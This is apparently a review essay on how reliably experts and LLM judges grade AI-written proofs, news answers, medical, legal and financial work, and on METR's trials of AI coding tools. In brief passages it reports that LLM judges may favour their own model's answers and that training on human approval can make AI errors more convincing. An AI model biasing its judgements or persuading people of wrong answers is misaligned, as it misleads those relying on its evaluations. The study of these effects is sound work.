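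According to First Proof, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil has six passes in the published June verdicts, so its gain is two only if the problem it lost to technical errors counts as solved. Abouzaid and colleagues had thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved that problem. Ten problems are too few to measure a gain of this size. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average will score five or lower in 37% of batches and seven or higher in 38%. The two batches also had different problems and referees. These scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, but the improvement is probably real because newer models also did better elsewhere.

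### Agreement on results and on reasoning

Even a separate score for correctness covers two judgements, whether the final result is right and whether the argument supports it. A referee can compare the final result with a known answer but has to follow the argument to judge its logic, so referees may well agree less often about the logic. In a hypothetical example, two referees might agree about the final result on 95 of 100 proofs, but about whether the proof contains incorrect logic on only 70.

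Disagreement between two referees about whether a proof's steps follow would be more worrying than the same amount of disagreement about whether the proof shows insight, since competent mathematicians may have different ideas of what counts as insight. If two referees disagree about whether a step follows, and mean the same thing by the question, one of them is wrong. If they disagreed in this way on 30 proofs out of 100, at least 30 of their 200 verdicts would be wrong, an average error rate of at least 15%. The true rate could be higher, because both referees can also be wrong about the same proof. Some disagreements might come only from wording, if one referee classes a missing explanation as incorrect logic and the other classes it as poor exposition.

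### Language models as judges

Refereeing on this scale takes a lot of work, and Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". Many projects therefore use LLM judges. Their developers can validate a judge against experts by comparing average scores or by comparing verdicts on individual proofs, and the judge may look much more reliable by one comparison than by the other. For example, if the experts and the judge each pass 20 of a system's 100 proofs, their averages match exactly, but they may have passed only ten of the same proofs, in which case the experts failed half of what the judge passed.

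*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested inexpensive LLM judges on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts had marked each proof from 0 to 7, and 94 of the proofs (21.6%) met the pass mark. A judge that failed every proof would therefore agree with the experts 78.4% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. The LLM judges' kappas ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 on ProofBench and from 0.60 to 0.72 on IMO-GradingBench, another set of proofs with expert marks.

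One of the judges, a DeepSeek model, came close to the experts on average. For each of the three models that wrote the proofs, its pass rate was between 3 and 7 percentage points below theirs. That may be good enough for comparing systems that are far apart. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to use a particular proof. If a judge passes the same share b of proofs as the experts do, the fraction of its passes that the experts would have failed is

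(1 − κ)(1 − b).

With b = 0.216, this is 21% for the best kappa and 31% for the worst. A judge that passes fewer proofs than the experts, as DeepSeek's did, should do somewhat better but probably still passes a fair number of bad proofs.

The DeepSeek judge was least strict with proofs by another DeepSeek model, though the difference was too small to establish favouritism. The judges could give only the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7, while the experts had given 122 of the proofs marks from 2 to 5. Competition problems are easier to judge than research problems because they have short solutions and established marking schemes. The models that wrote the ProofBench proofs are no longer among the best, and gaps in newer models' proofs may be harder to spot.

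The marks LLM judges give also depend on the standard they are given. *QEDBench* (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training mark university-level proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, and used two rubrics to test how much the wording affects automatic grading. One rubric follows the textbook definitions of a particular course, while the other requires basic correctness and lets a proof rely on what any expert would know. A proof that uses a well-known theorem might satisfy the second rubric but lose marks under the first if the course expects students to prove the theorem. An LLM judge and a professor may therefore disagree about a proof even if both have read it correctly. The experts did not write the rubrics; GPT-5.2 Pro wrote both, and another AI model checked them.

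In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model's critique is less reliable than a check by a proof assistant such as Lean, which rejects every invalid step. A language model may accept a flawed proof because it is smoothly written, as people do. LLM judges are useful for sorting large numbers of proofs so that experts can start with the promising ones, but their approval is weak grounds for announcing a theorem.

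### What false acceptances do to a score

Human and machine graders both sometimes accept wrong proofs, and this matters most when correct proofs are rare. If a system writes 100 proofs and 10 are correct, a grader who accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones will pass, on average, 9.5 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones. The system then scores 18.5% instead of 10%, and about half of the proofs that passed are wrong, even though the grader judges more than 90% of the proofs correctly.

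In general, if a share b of the proofs is correct, and the grader accepts a share s of the correct proofs and a share f of the wrong ones, the measured score is

q = bs + (1 − b)f.

The table shows the effect for the same grader, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10.

| Correct proofs in 100 | Proofs that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | 49% |
| 30 | 35.5 | 20% |
| 50 | 52.5 | 10% |
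| 90 | 86.5 | 1% |

False acceptances mainly raise the scores of weak systems, while wrong answer keys mainly lower those of strong ones. With this grader, a system that wrote 90 correct proofs would score less than five times as high as one that wrote 10, rather than nine times as high.

Someone who knows the grader's error rates can correct the score by solving for b:

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

For q = 0.185, this gives the true 10%. However, the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the analyst assumes that the grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs when the true rate is 10%, the formula gives 15%. Organisers could estimate f by planting proofs with known errors among the submissions, preferably errors at the difficult steps, since graders will catch obvious slips more often than subtle errors.

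Requiring two graders to accept a proof helps a lot if they make their mistakes independently. With 10 correct proofs in 100, they would accept about 9 correct proofs and 0.9 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. But both graders may well miss the same convincing false step. If the second grader accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepted, 4.5 wrong proofs will get through, a third of the total accepted.

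If the referees had the single grader's error rates, about two of the 17 solutions they passed in First Proof's second batch would be wrong. The real number is probably lower, because at least two specialists read each solution and could compare it with a human proof. First Proof also published the solutions and the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can look for errors that the referees missed.

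## Agreement among experts who grade professional work

A referee who finds a false step in a proof can often settle a disagreement by showing it to the other referees. Specialists who grade a news summary, a treatment plan or a financial report have fewer ways to settle disagreements, so researchers usually ask several of them to grade the same AI output and report how well the graders agree. Experts tend to agree more on narrow questions than on open ones, but agreement also depends a good deal on whether their instructions state exactly what separates one grade from another.

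### News: sources, claims and neutrality

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Forum AI built to evaluate AI answers about politics and current events. Specialists independently labelled each item under written guidelines. In the narrowest task, they classified cited sources as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. On about 150 citations, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

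They also marked whether each source was a state-controlled news outlet, with an alpha of 0.69 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83), compared with 0.93 on an earlier set. The guidelines count Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, so graders have to judge an outlet's editorial independence. A fixed formula turns the two labels into a source-quality score. No expert gave that score directly, so neither coefficient measures whether experts would agree with it.

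Graders agreed much less on whether factual claims were true. Alpha was 0.39 on about 300 claims, although the graders had fact-checking experience and could look things up. Wilde and colleagues read the graders' explanations and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the United Nations Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers may find the same government statements and still disagree on whether those governments count as "most states".

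The experts agreed better on whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha 0.72 on about 160 answers). This sounds like a more subjective question, but for neutrality they followed a flowchart with named rules and examples for each type of question. Their agreement mainly shows that different people can apply Forum AI's rules consistently. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could dispute the rules.

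### Medicine, law and finance

Medical graders also agree more closely when they rate small units of work. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated single actions, such as ordering a urine culture, instead of whole answers. Each of 4,249 actions received three ratings for how far its benefit outweighed its harm. For actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. The two-point margin is lenient. The scale is adapted from a nine-point scale whose top three points mean "appropriate". If the adapted version keeps that layout, the ratings of three experts who all consider an action appropriate will always fall within two points of each other. The figure also leaves out the uncertain actions in between, where experts are most likely to differ.

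OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the test of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, has a much larger set of expert grades. Physicians decided whether an AI response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Almost every case had two graders, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance would produce 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% agreement. The observed 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

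Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's range of 55% to 75% for agreement, both among physicians and between physicians and the LLM judge, GPT-4.1. The 77.5% agreement is above that range, so the range probably refers to a different measure. On a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

Agreement in law and finance is somewhat higher when experts check specific criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts marked answers to 101 tasks with a kappa of 0.589. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which tests the writing of financial reports, financial analysts with about ten years' experience averaged 0.622. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports 0.64 to 0.84 for three finance professionals, but they were assessing whether an LLM judge's verdicts met their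 expectations. If they saw those verdicts first, the verdicts may have pulled them towards the same answer.

In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests long financial tasks, graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986. Correlation ignores constant differences in severity, so two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one always gives ten points less than the other. The graders disagreed about whether a financial model was built so that others could verify and maintain it, but rarely about whether the numbers were right. *ICBCBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.638 between experts who scored whole financial reports, and their scores for the same report differed by 15 points on average.

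### GDPval: choosing the better piece of work

OpenAI's GDPval asks for a single overall judgement. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism, and published results for 220 of them. An expert in the occupation sees unlabelled work by a model and by a human professional, and decides which is better or declares a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. (The labels were gone, but some models could still be recognised by their style, and Grok occasionally named itself.)

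Agreement between two graders is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where each grader's score H is 1 if she prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Experts averaged 70.8%. Two graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin would average 50%, so the experts were about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for weaker models, partly because their faults are obvious and partly because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins.

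Grading errors also pull win rates towards 50%. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is better in each pair, and graders make independent mistakes. Agreement of 70.8% then implies that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work is better in 30% of comparisons would appear to win 37%, while a win rate close to 50% would hardly change. The best model in the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, so random error does little to explain how close it came to the professionals.

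But it may be wrong to assume that one piece of work is really better. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A manager who needs slides for a client tomorrow and one who needs reliable figures could reasonably choose differently.

### Two studies with negative coefficients

Agreement was lowest in two studies that used broad rating scales. In the first, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session together to discuss the scales and practise. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Even at the top of that range, only about 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses.

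Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI system can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, while another gave scores from 3 to 5. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second scored 4. In later interviews, the first psychiatrist said she gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

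Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Alpha compares the disagreement within each response with the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

If one expert gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, the squared difference between their scores would always be 4. Two scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ only half the time, so the expected squared difference would be 2 and alpha would be 1 − 4/2 = −1. Alpha can therefore be negative when experts consistently apply different standards, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. That seems to be what happened here.

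Jafari and colleagues attribute the differences to three clinical philosophies: one psychiatrist put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one stressed cultural context. The interviews make this explanation convincing for boundaries, but it is less certain for the other criteria because each philosophy had only one representative, who may also have differed for personal reasons. The researchers also say that the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries saw the most potential harm. But they describe the harm scales in two incompatible ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. If 5 was best, that psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm.

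The experts disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, where the average deviation was about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. The difference is modest, but hallucinations and suicide are among the most dangerous cases.

In the second study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to plan and carry out a research analysis of which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated the overall quality of 21 outputs from 1 to 7, and the intraclass correlation between their ratings was −0.15.

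A true share of variation cannot be negative, but an estimate can be. In the simplest version for two raters, the estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W),

where B measures how much the outputs' average scores vary and W measures how much the two scores for the same output differ. If one expert gives two outputs a 5 and a 6 and the other gives them a 6 and a 5, both outputs average 5.5. B is then zero and the ICC is −1. In a small sample, a value slightly below zero usually means that the ratings contain no detectable common ranking.

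The lung-cancer experts disagreed moderately, by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. They rated most outputs fairly well, and the outputs were probably too similar for them to distinguish. Yao and colleagues were testing a package of research instructions from their own company, which raised the average score by only 0.39 points. That gain is smaller than the typical gap between the two experts, so it can't establish that the instructions helped. Yao and colleagues treat the result as a reason for a larger study.

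The table orders these results roughly from narrow to open questions. The coefficients measure different things, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study and task | Sample | Instrument | Agreement among experts | Experts and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues: type of source | About 150 citations | Six categories | α = 0.83 | Not given as α |
| Same: state control | About 150 citations | Yes or no | α = 0.69 | Not given as α |
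| Same: truth of claims | About 300 claims | True or false | α = 0.39 | Not given as α |
| Same: neutrality | About 160 answers | Flowchart, pass or fail | α = 0.72 | Not given as α |
| Wu and colleagues: clinical actions | 4,249 actions, three ratings each | Benefit and harm scale | 95.5% within two points | – |
| HealthBench: medical answers | 29,511 cases, mostly two physicians each | Criterion met or not | 77.5% (κ ≈ 0.36) | About the same |
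| *PRBench*: professional reasoning | 101 tasks, two experts | Criterion met or not | κ = 0.589 | κ = 0.535–0.605 |
| *FinResearchBench II*: financial reports | 4,052 items | Rubric items | κ = 0.622 | κ = 0.694 |
| *ICBCBench*: financial reports | Long reports | Expert rubric, total score | ρ = 0.638 | ρ = 0.643 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: work in 44 occupations | 220 tasks | Which of two is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
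| Jafari and colleagues: mental health | 360 responses, three psychiatrists | Eight scales, 1 to 5 | ICC = 0.087–0.295 | – |
| Yao and colleagues: research analysis | 21 outputs, two experts | Overall quality, 1 to 7 | ICC = −0.15 | – |

### Three causes of disagreement

Low agreement may come from careless or untrained graders, a vague rubric, or real differences in professional standards. The remedy depends on the cause.

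Careless graders should stand out from their colleagues or contradict themselves. In HealthBench, hardly any physicians stood out. Differences in their leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can tell whether the physicians contradicted themselves, because none graded the same case twice. Such inconsistency could matter a lot, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at a borderline type of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

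Training is the natural remedy for inexperienced graders, but it is hard to say how much it helps, because Jafari and colleagues trained all their psychiatrists together, with no untrained group for comparison. A better rubric does little for graders who don't read it carefully. Averaging several verdicts reduces random slips. Adjudication, in which a senior expert rules on disputed items, also catches slips but costs more.

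Careful experts will interpret a vague rubric differently, so its wording needs to change. When Forum AI refined its guidelines for classifying sources, agreement (alpha) on one set rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Clearer rubrics also help LLM judges agree with experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which tests personal health assistants, replacing general principles with a structured rubric raised the intraclass correlation between automatic and expert scores from 0.291 to 0.876. *FrontierFinance* reports that using a rubric raised the correlation from 0.204 to 0.627, but someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the version without a rubric, which made the rubric look better.

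Training graders on a vague rubric can teach them a shared interpretation that readers of the rubric won't know about. Adjudication helps if the project uses the disputes to rewrite unclear rules, as Goldfarb and colleagues recommend.

Graders can also disagree because the question is vague. HealthBench physicians had separately labelled some conversations as lacking information or ambiguously worded. Graders split on 28.0% of cases from these conversations, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the question was complete but the medicine was uncertain. Perhaps medical uncertainty added little disagreement because graders could agree that a good answer should admit it. Supplying the missing facts would probably reduce disagreement only somewhat, since these labels explain about 3% of its variation.

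A project can also raise agreement by dropping difficult criteria. *FinResearchBench II* keeps only criteria that three LLM judges apply unanimously, and its designers say they prefer a smaller set that graders can apply reproducibly. This makes the scores more stable, but the remaining criteria may not cover the qualities of a report that take judgement to assess.

When experts hold different professional standards, more training may make them agree without resolving the underlying dispute. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions would make experts conform to the group. If a stricter rubric required every response to say that it comes from an AI, the psychiatrists would agree about boundaries, but only because the rubric's author had decided the question for them. Adjudication similarly adopts one expert's standard. Evidence about patient outcomes could settle part of the dispute,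 such as whether reminders that they are talking to an AI drive people away, but not how to weigh lost contact against misplaced trust.

### One adjudicated label or the whole spread

Forum AI uses adjudication to get a single label for each item. The main argument for this is that developers have to make decisions even when experts disagree, as psychiatrists do about whether a system should remind users that it is an AI. Adjudication also lets experts correct plain mistakes, which would have the same standing as considered opinions if every verdict were published.

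Jafari and colleagues would keep the differences between experts' ratings rather than average them, at least where reliability is poor. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist believed was right. They suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, then reporting the ratings by approach. They also argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system will make and who will suffer from them. Large disagreements could instead trigger a human review or more cautious behaviour by the system.

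The rule for combining experts' grades can change the headline result. Suppose three experts grade 100 responses. All three pass 60, exactly two pass another 25, and at most one passes the other 15. The system scores 85% by majority vote, but 60% if a pass requires all three experts. A reader who sees only the 85% cannot know that the experts disagreed on 25 of the passes.

Adjudication is most justified when new evidence could change an expert's mind, as with a claim about what governments have said. When experts differ in values, it is more honest to publish the spread of their verdicts, and this takes little extra work because the experts have already given them. A project can also publish an adjudicated label alongside the original ones. However, a useful spread requires more graders than most projects employ. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements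 are one against one and don't show which view is more common.

### Why an LLM judge inherits the experts' weaknesses

Several of these projects report that an LLM judge agrees with experts at least about as well as the experts agree with one another. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, found an average kappa of 0.589 between its judge and three lawyers on 50 tasks, and recommends such judges as a cheap substitute. But an LLM judge can reach this level of agreement by grading more consistently than experts do, without having better judgement.

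Suppose each expert's score is a common part plus an independent random error. The gap between two experts' scores then includes two random errors, while the gap between an expert and a judge with no random error includes only one. This may be why the LLM judges in *ICBCBench* were closer to the experts (12 points on average) than the experts were to one another (15 points). Borgohain and Mariathas give a similar explanation for another medical study, in which a panel of LLM judges slightly outperformed clinicians on agreement.

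A judge can correlate more strongly with each expert than the experts do with each other, so the correlation between experts is not the "consensus ceiling" that *ICBCBench* calls it. If two experts' scores correlate at r only because of a component they share, a judge that reproduced that component exactly would correlate with each expert at √r. For r = 0.638 this is 0.80, well above the 0.643 that the LLM judges reached. The shared component includes any biases the experts have in common, so even a judge at 0.80 might partly be reproducing those biases.

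When experts disagree on an item, a judge trained on the majority or adjudicated label learns one side's answer. It may apply that answer more consistently than any expert does, so people who see only the scores it gives can't tell that the experts disagreed. If the experts share a mistake, a judge that copies it will score higher against their labels than one that avoids it, just as with a wrong answer key.

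Forum AI found some evidence of this problem. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the LLM judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review covered only claims the judge and the experts disagreed on, so it could not find errors they shared. Planting known errors would be one way to look for those.

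LLM judges also add their own mistakes. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers agreed closely when the rubric divided a case into separate legal issues, but the LLM judges accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the right ones. The length of an answer can also sway automatic grading, and HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 clinicians' queries that *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, adjusts its scores for it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, uses two LLM judges, one of them supervised by physicians, where HealthBench uses one, though a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

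GDPval's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own answers. The same concern applies to *NewsBench*. Its judge of factual claims uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and it found at least one false claim in 8.9% of answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, compared with 41.1% of answers from Claude. ChatGPT may have been more accurate. But Claude's answers averaged 17 claims, and a judge that wrongly rejected just 3% of true claims would find a false claim in about 40% of flawless answers of that length (1 − 0.97¹⁷). The judge clearly didn't reject ChatGPT's claims that often, so the comparison depends on whether it wrongly rejected true claims at the same rate for both systems. Researchers could check this with a judge built on another developer's model, or with experts who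 did not know which system had written each claim.

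## Controlled experiments on expert judgement

In controlled experiments, researchers can check expert judgement against mistakes they planted themselves, or against the effect of AI, measured by randomly assigning who can use it. They can learn more this way than from seeing whether experts agree with one another or with an LLM judge, because those who agree may all be wrong. These experiments have tested how well experts catch errors in AI output, whether labels sway their ratings, and how well they estimate what AI adds to people's work.

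### Planted errors in teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested both an LLM judge that scores teaching videos and the people who might supervise it. Twelve raters with teaching experience each watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, which gave 120 items. In the first round, they did not see the judge's scores. In the second, they saw its score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

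Dong and colleagues replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the judge could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors. They later discarded eight of these errors as invalid, for example because the experts had no clear consensus on the item. That left 26 wrong scores, nine too generous and 17 too harsh.

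The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they marked their agreement as 1 or 2. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which are the largest the scale allows.

At these rates, many of an expert's objections would be mistaken if real errors were rare. If 10 of a judge's 100 scores were wrong, the expert would reject about four of the wrong scores and nine of the 90 correct ones, so roughly two in three objections would be mistaken.

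The experts kept most of their own ratings, changing 21% on items with a planted error and 17% on items where the judge was about right. It is less clear how often the planted errors misled them. Dong and colleagues say 17% of the revised ratings moved towards the planted error, which would be about 11 of the 312 ratings on those items. But they compare this figure with the share of helpful changes on correct items, 16%, which they calculate from all ratings, not just revised ones. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 moved towards the error, which is most of the changes on those items.

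The judge's unaltered scores seem to have helped somewhat. On the 86 items without planted scores, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments. Measured against the experts' blind ratings, the gain was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos a second time without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. Agreement between the experts also rose (from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50), but they had all just seen the same score, which would tend to make their ratings more alike even if it was wrong.

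The judge noticed at least one real error that the whole panel missed. In a video about meiosis, a type of cell division, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Teaching experience was evidently not enough to catch this error, and adding a biologist to the panel would have helped more than adding another teacher.

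Researchers have found that training AI systems on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing, so experts may find the errors a system makes on its own harder to catch than errors that experimenters plant.

### Knowing or guessing that AI wrote the work

Experts' ratings can also depend on who they believe wrote the text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or an AI system had written it. They could not tell the two apart, and they rated the AI advice higher for emotional and motivational empathy. Yet about 94% of them preferred the advice they believed came from an expert, regardless of who had actually written it.

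The clinicians formed their own beliefs about who had written what, so this result may not reflect a strong prejudice against AI. A clinician who found a piece of advice excellent may have concluded that an expert wrote it. In that case, her opinion of the advice shaped her belief about the author rather than the reverse.

Researchers can separate the effect of knowing a text's source from the effect of the text itself by assigning source labels at random. In *Me vs. the machine?*, all participants read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, less authentic and lower in quality. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compared a human expert's advice with an AI system's. When participants knew the source, they rated the expert's advice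 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale. When they did not, they rated the AI advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

An AI label does not always lower a text's ratings. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate when it carried an AI label. But in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that labels had no systematic effect on the average ratings that 254 people gave very short stories. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written, so an unchanged average may hide opposite reactions.

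Experience with AI may not protect people from this bias. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged fallacies in written comments, and source labels swayed them even though they reported high familiarity with AI. The bias also affects LLM judges. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, under true labels, false labels or none. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human-written, the models more strongly. In a second experiment with only AI judges, the label made a difference of about 26 percentage points, whichever model had written the text. A project that hides the source from its experts should therefore hide it from its LLM judge too.

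The people who saw random labels in these experiments were mostly ordinary readers, and the clinicians saw no labels, so it is uncertain how much labels affect specialists. The effect probably depends on the task. A label can easily influence a rating of empathy, but it should matter less to a mathematician who has found a counterexample.

Removing the labels may not keep evaluators from recognizing the source of an answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared answers by ChatGPT and by physicians to questions about medication. They were formally blind to the source, but all three could reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's. They had also co-written the study, so their expectations may have affected the result. Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking evaluators to guess the source of each answer, and they can publish how often the guesses were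 right.

A bias against AI work matters most when experts choose between a person's work and an AI system's, as they do in GDPval. First Proof's referees knew that AI had written every solution, so this bias would have lowered all the systems' grades but not necessarily changed how the systems ranked.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Estimating how much AI helps is harder in one respect than grading its output. Someone who has finished a job with AI knows how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. METR measured both times in an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

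The developers listed real issues that they wanted to resolve, such as bugs and requests for new features. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

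Choosing the issues before the coin flip was important. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and developers who use AI can produce more of both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. In METR's trial the work was fixed in advance, and the outcome was the time it took:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

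A negative S means that AI saved time. The simple averages gave S = 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made the work take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

In the study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete their work when they used AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for forecasts, giving them details of the projects and offering them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

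The developers were much better at predicting which issues would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. This is compatible with their mistake about AI's effect on completion times. If AI makes every issue take 19% longer and a developer expects it to make every issue take 24% less time, her forecasts can still rank the issues perfectly.

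Feedback probably explains the difference. Developers learn how long each issue took when they finish it, so they have had years of practice at comparing issues. They almost never do the same issue both with and without AI, so they don't get the same practice at judging what AI contributes. Their estimate moved by only four points after many hours of using the tools during the trial.

Screen recordings suggest that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster than it was.

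### Objections to the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. The likely causes include the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with their projects, and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated), and it had no access to the unwritten rules that long-standing contributors had learned.

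The sample of sixteen developers is small. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, so unfamiliarity with the tool could explain the slowdown. However, Becker and colleagues report that those who had used it were slowed by a similar amount, and that developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This makes a brief learning period an unlikely explanation, though it does not rule out gains after several hundred hours.

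Developers may have been slower with AI because the experiment led them to use it when they normally wouldn't. Some reported this, but the slowdown was similar among those who said they had used AI normally. Developers may also have used AI to do more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which fits this explanation, but those who said that their issues had grown in scope were slowed less than the rest. With so few developers, none of these subgroup comparisons is strong evidence, as Becker and colleagues warn.

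The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, so their reports could have been biased. But other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results, and bias could explain the finding only if it ran against the developers' own belief that AI was saving time.

Another criticism, from the technology newsletter Platformer, is that such studies lag far behind AI development. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to later tools or to people starting a small project from scratch, as Becker and colleagues themselves note. It is a weaker objection to their finding about expert judgement, because the developers and outside experts misjudged the effect of the tools the developers were actually using.

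### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut task time by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

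METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

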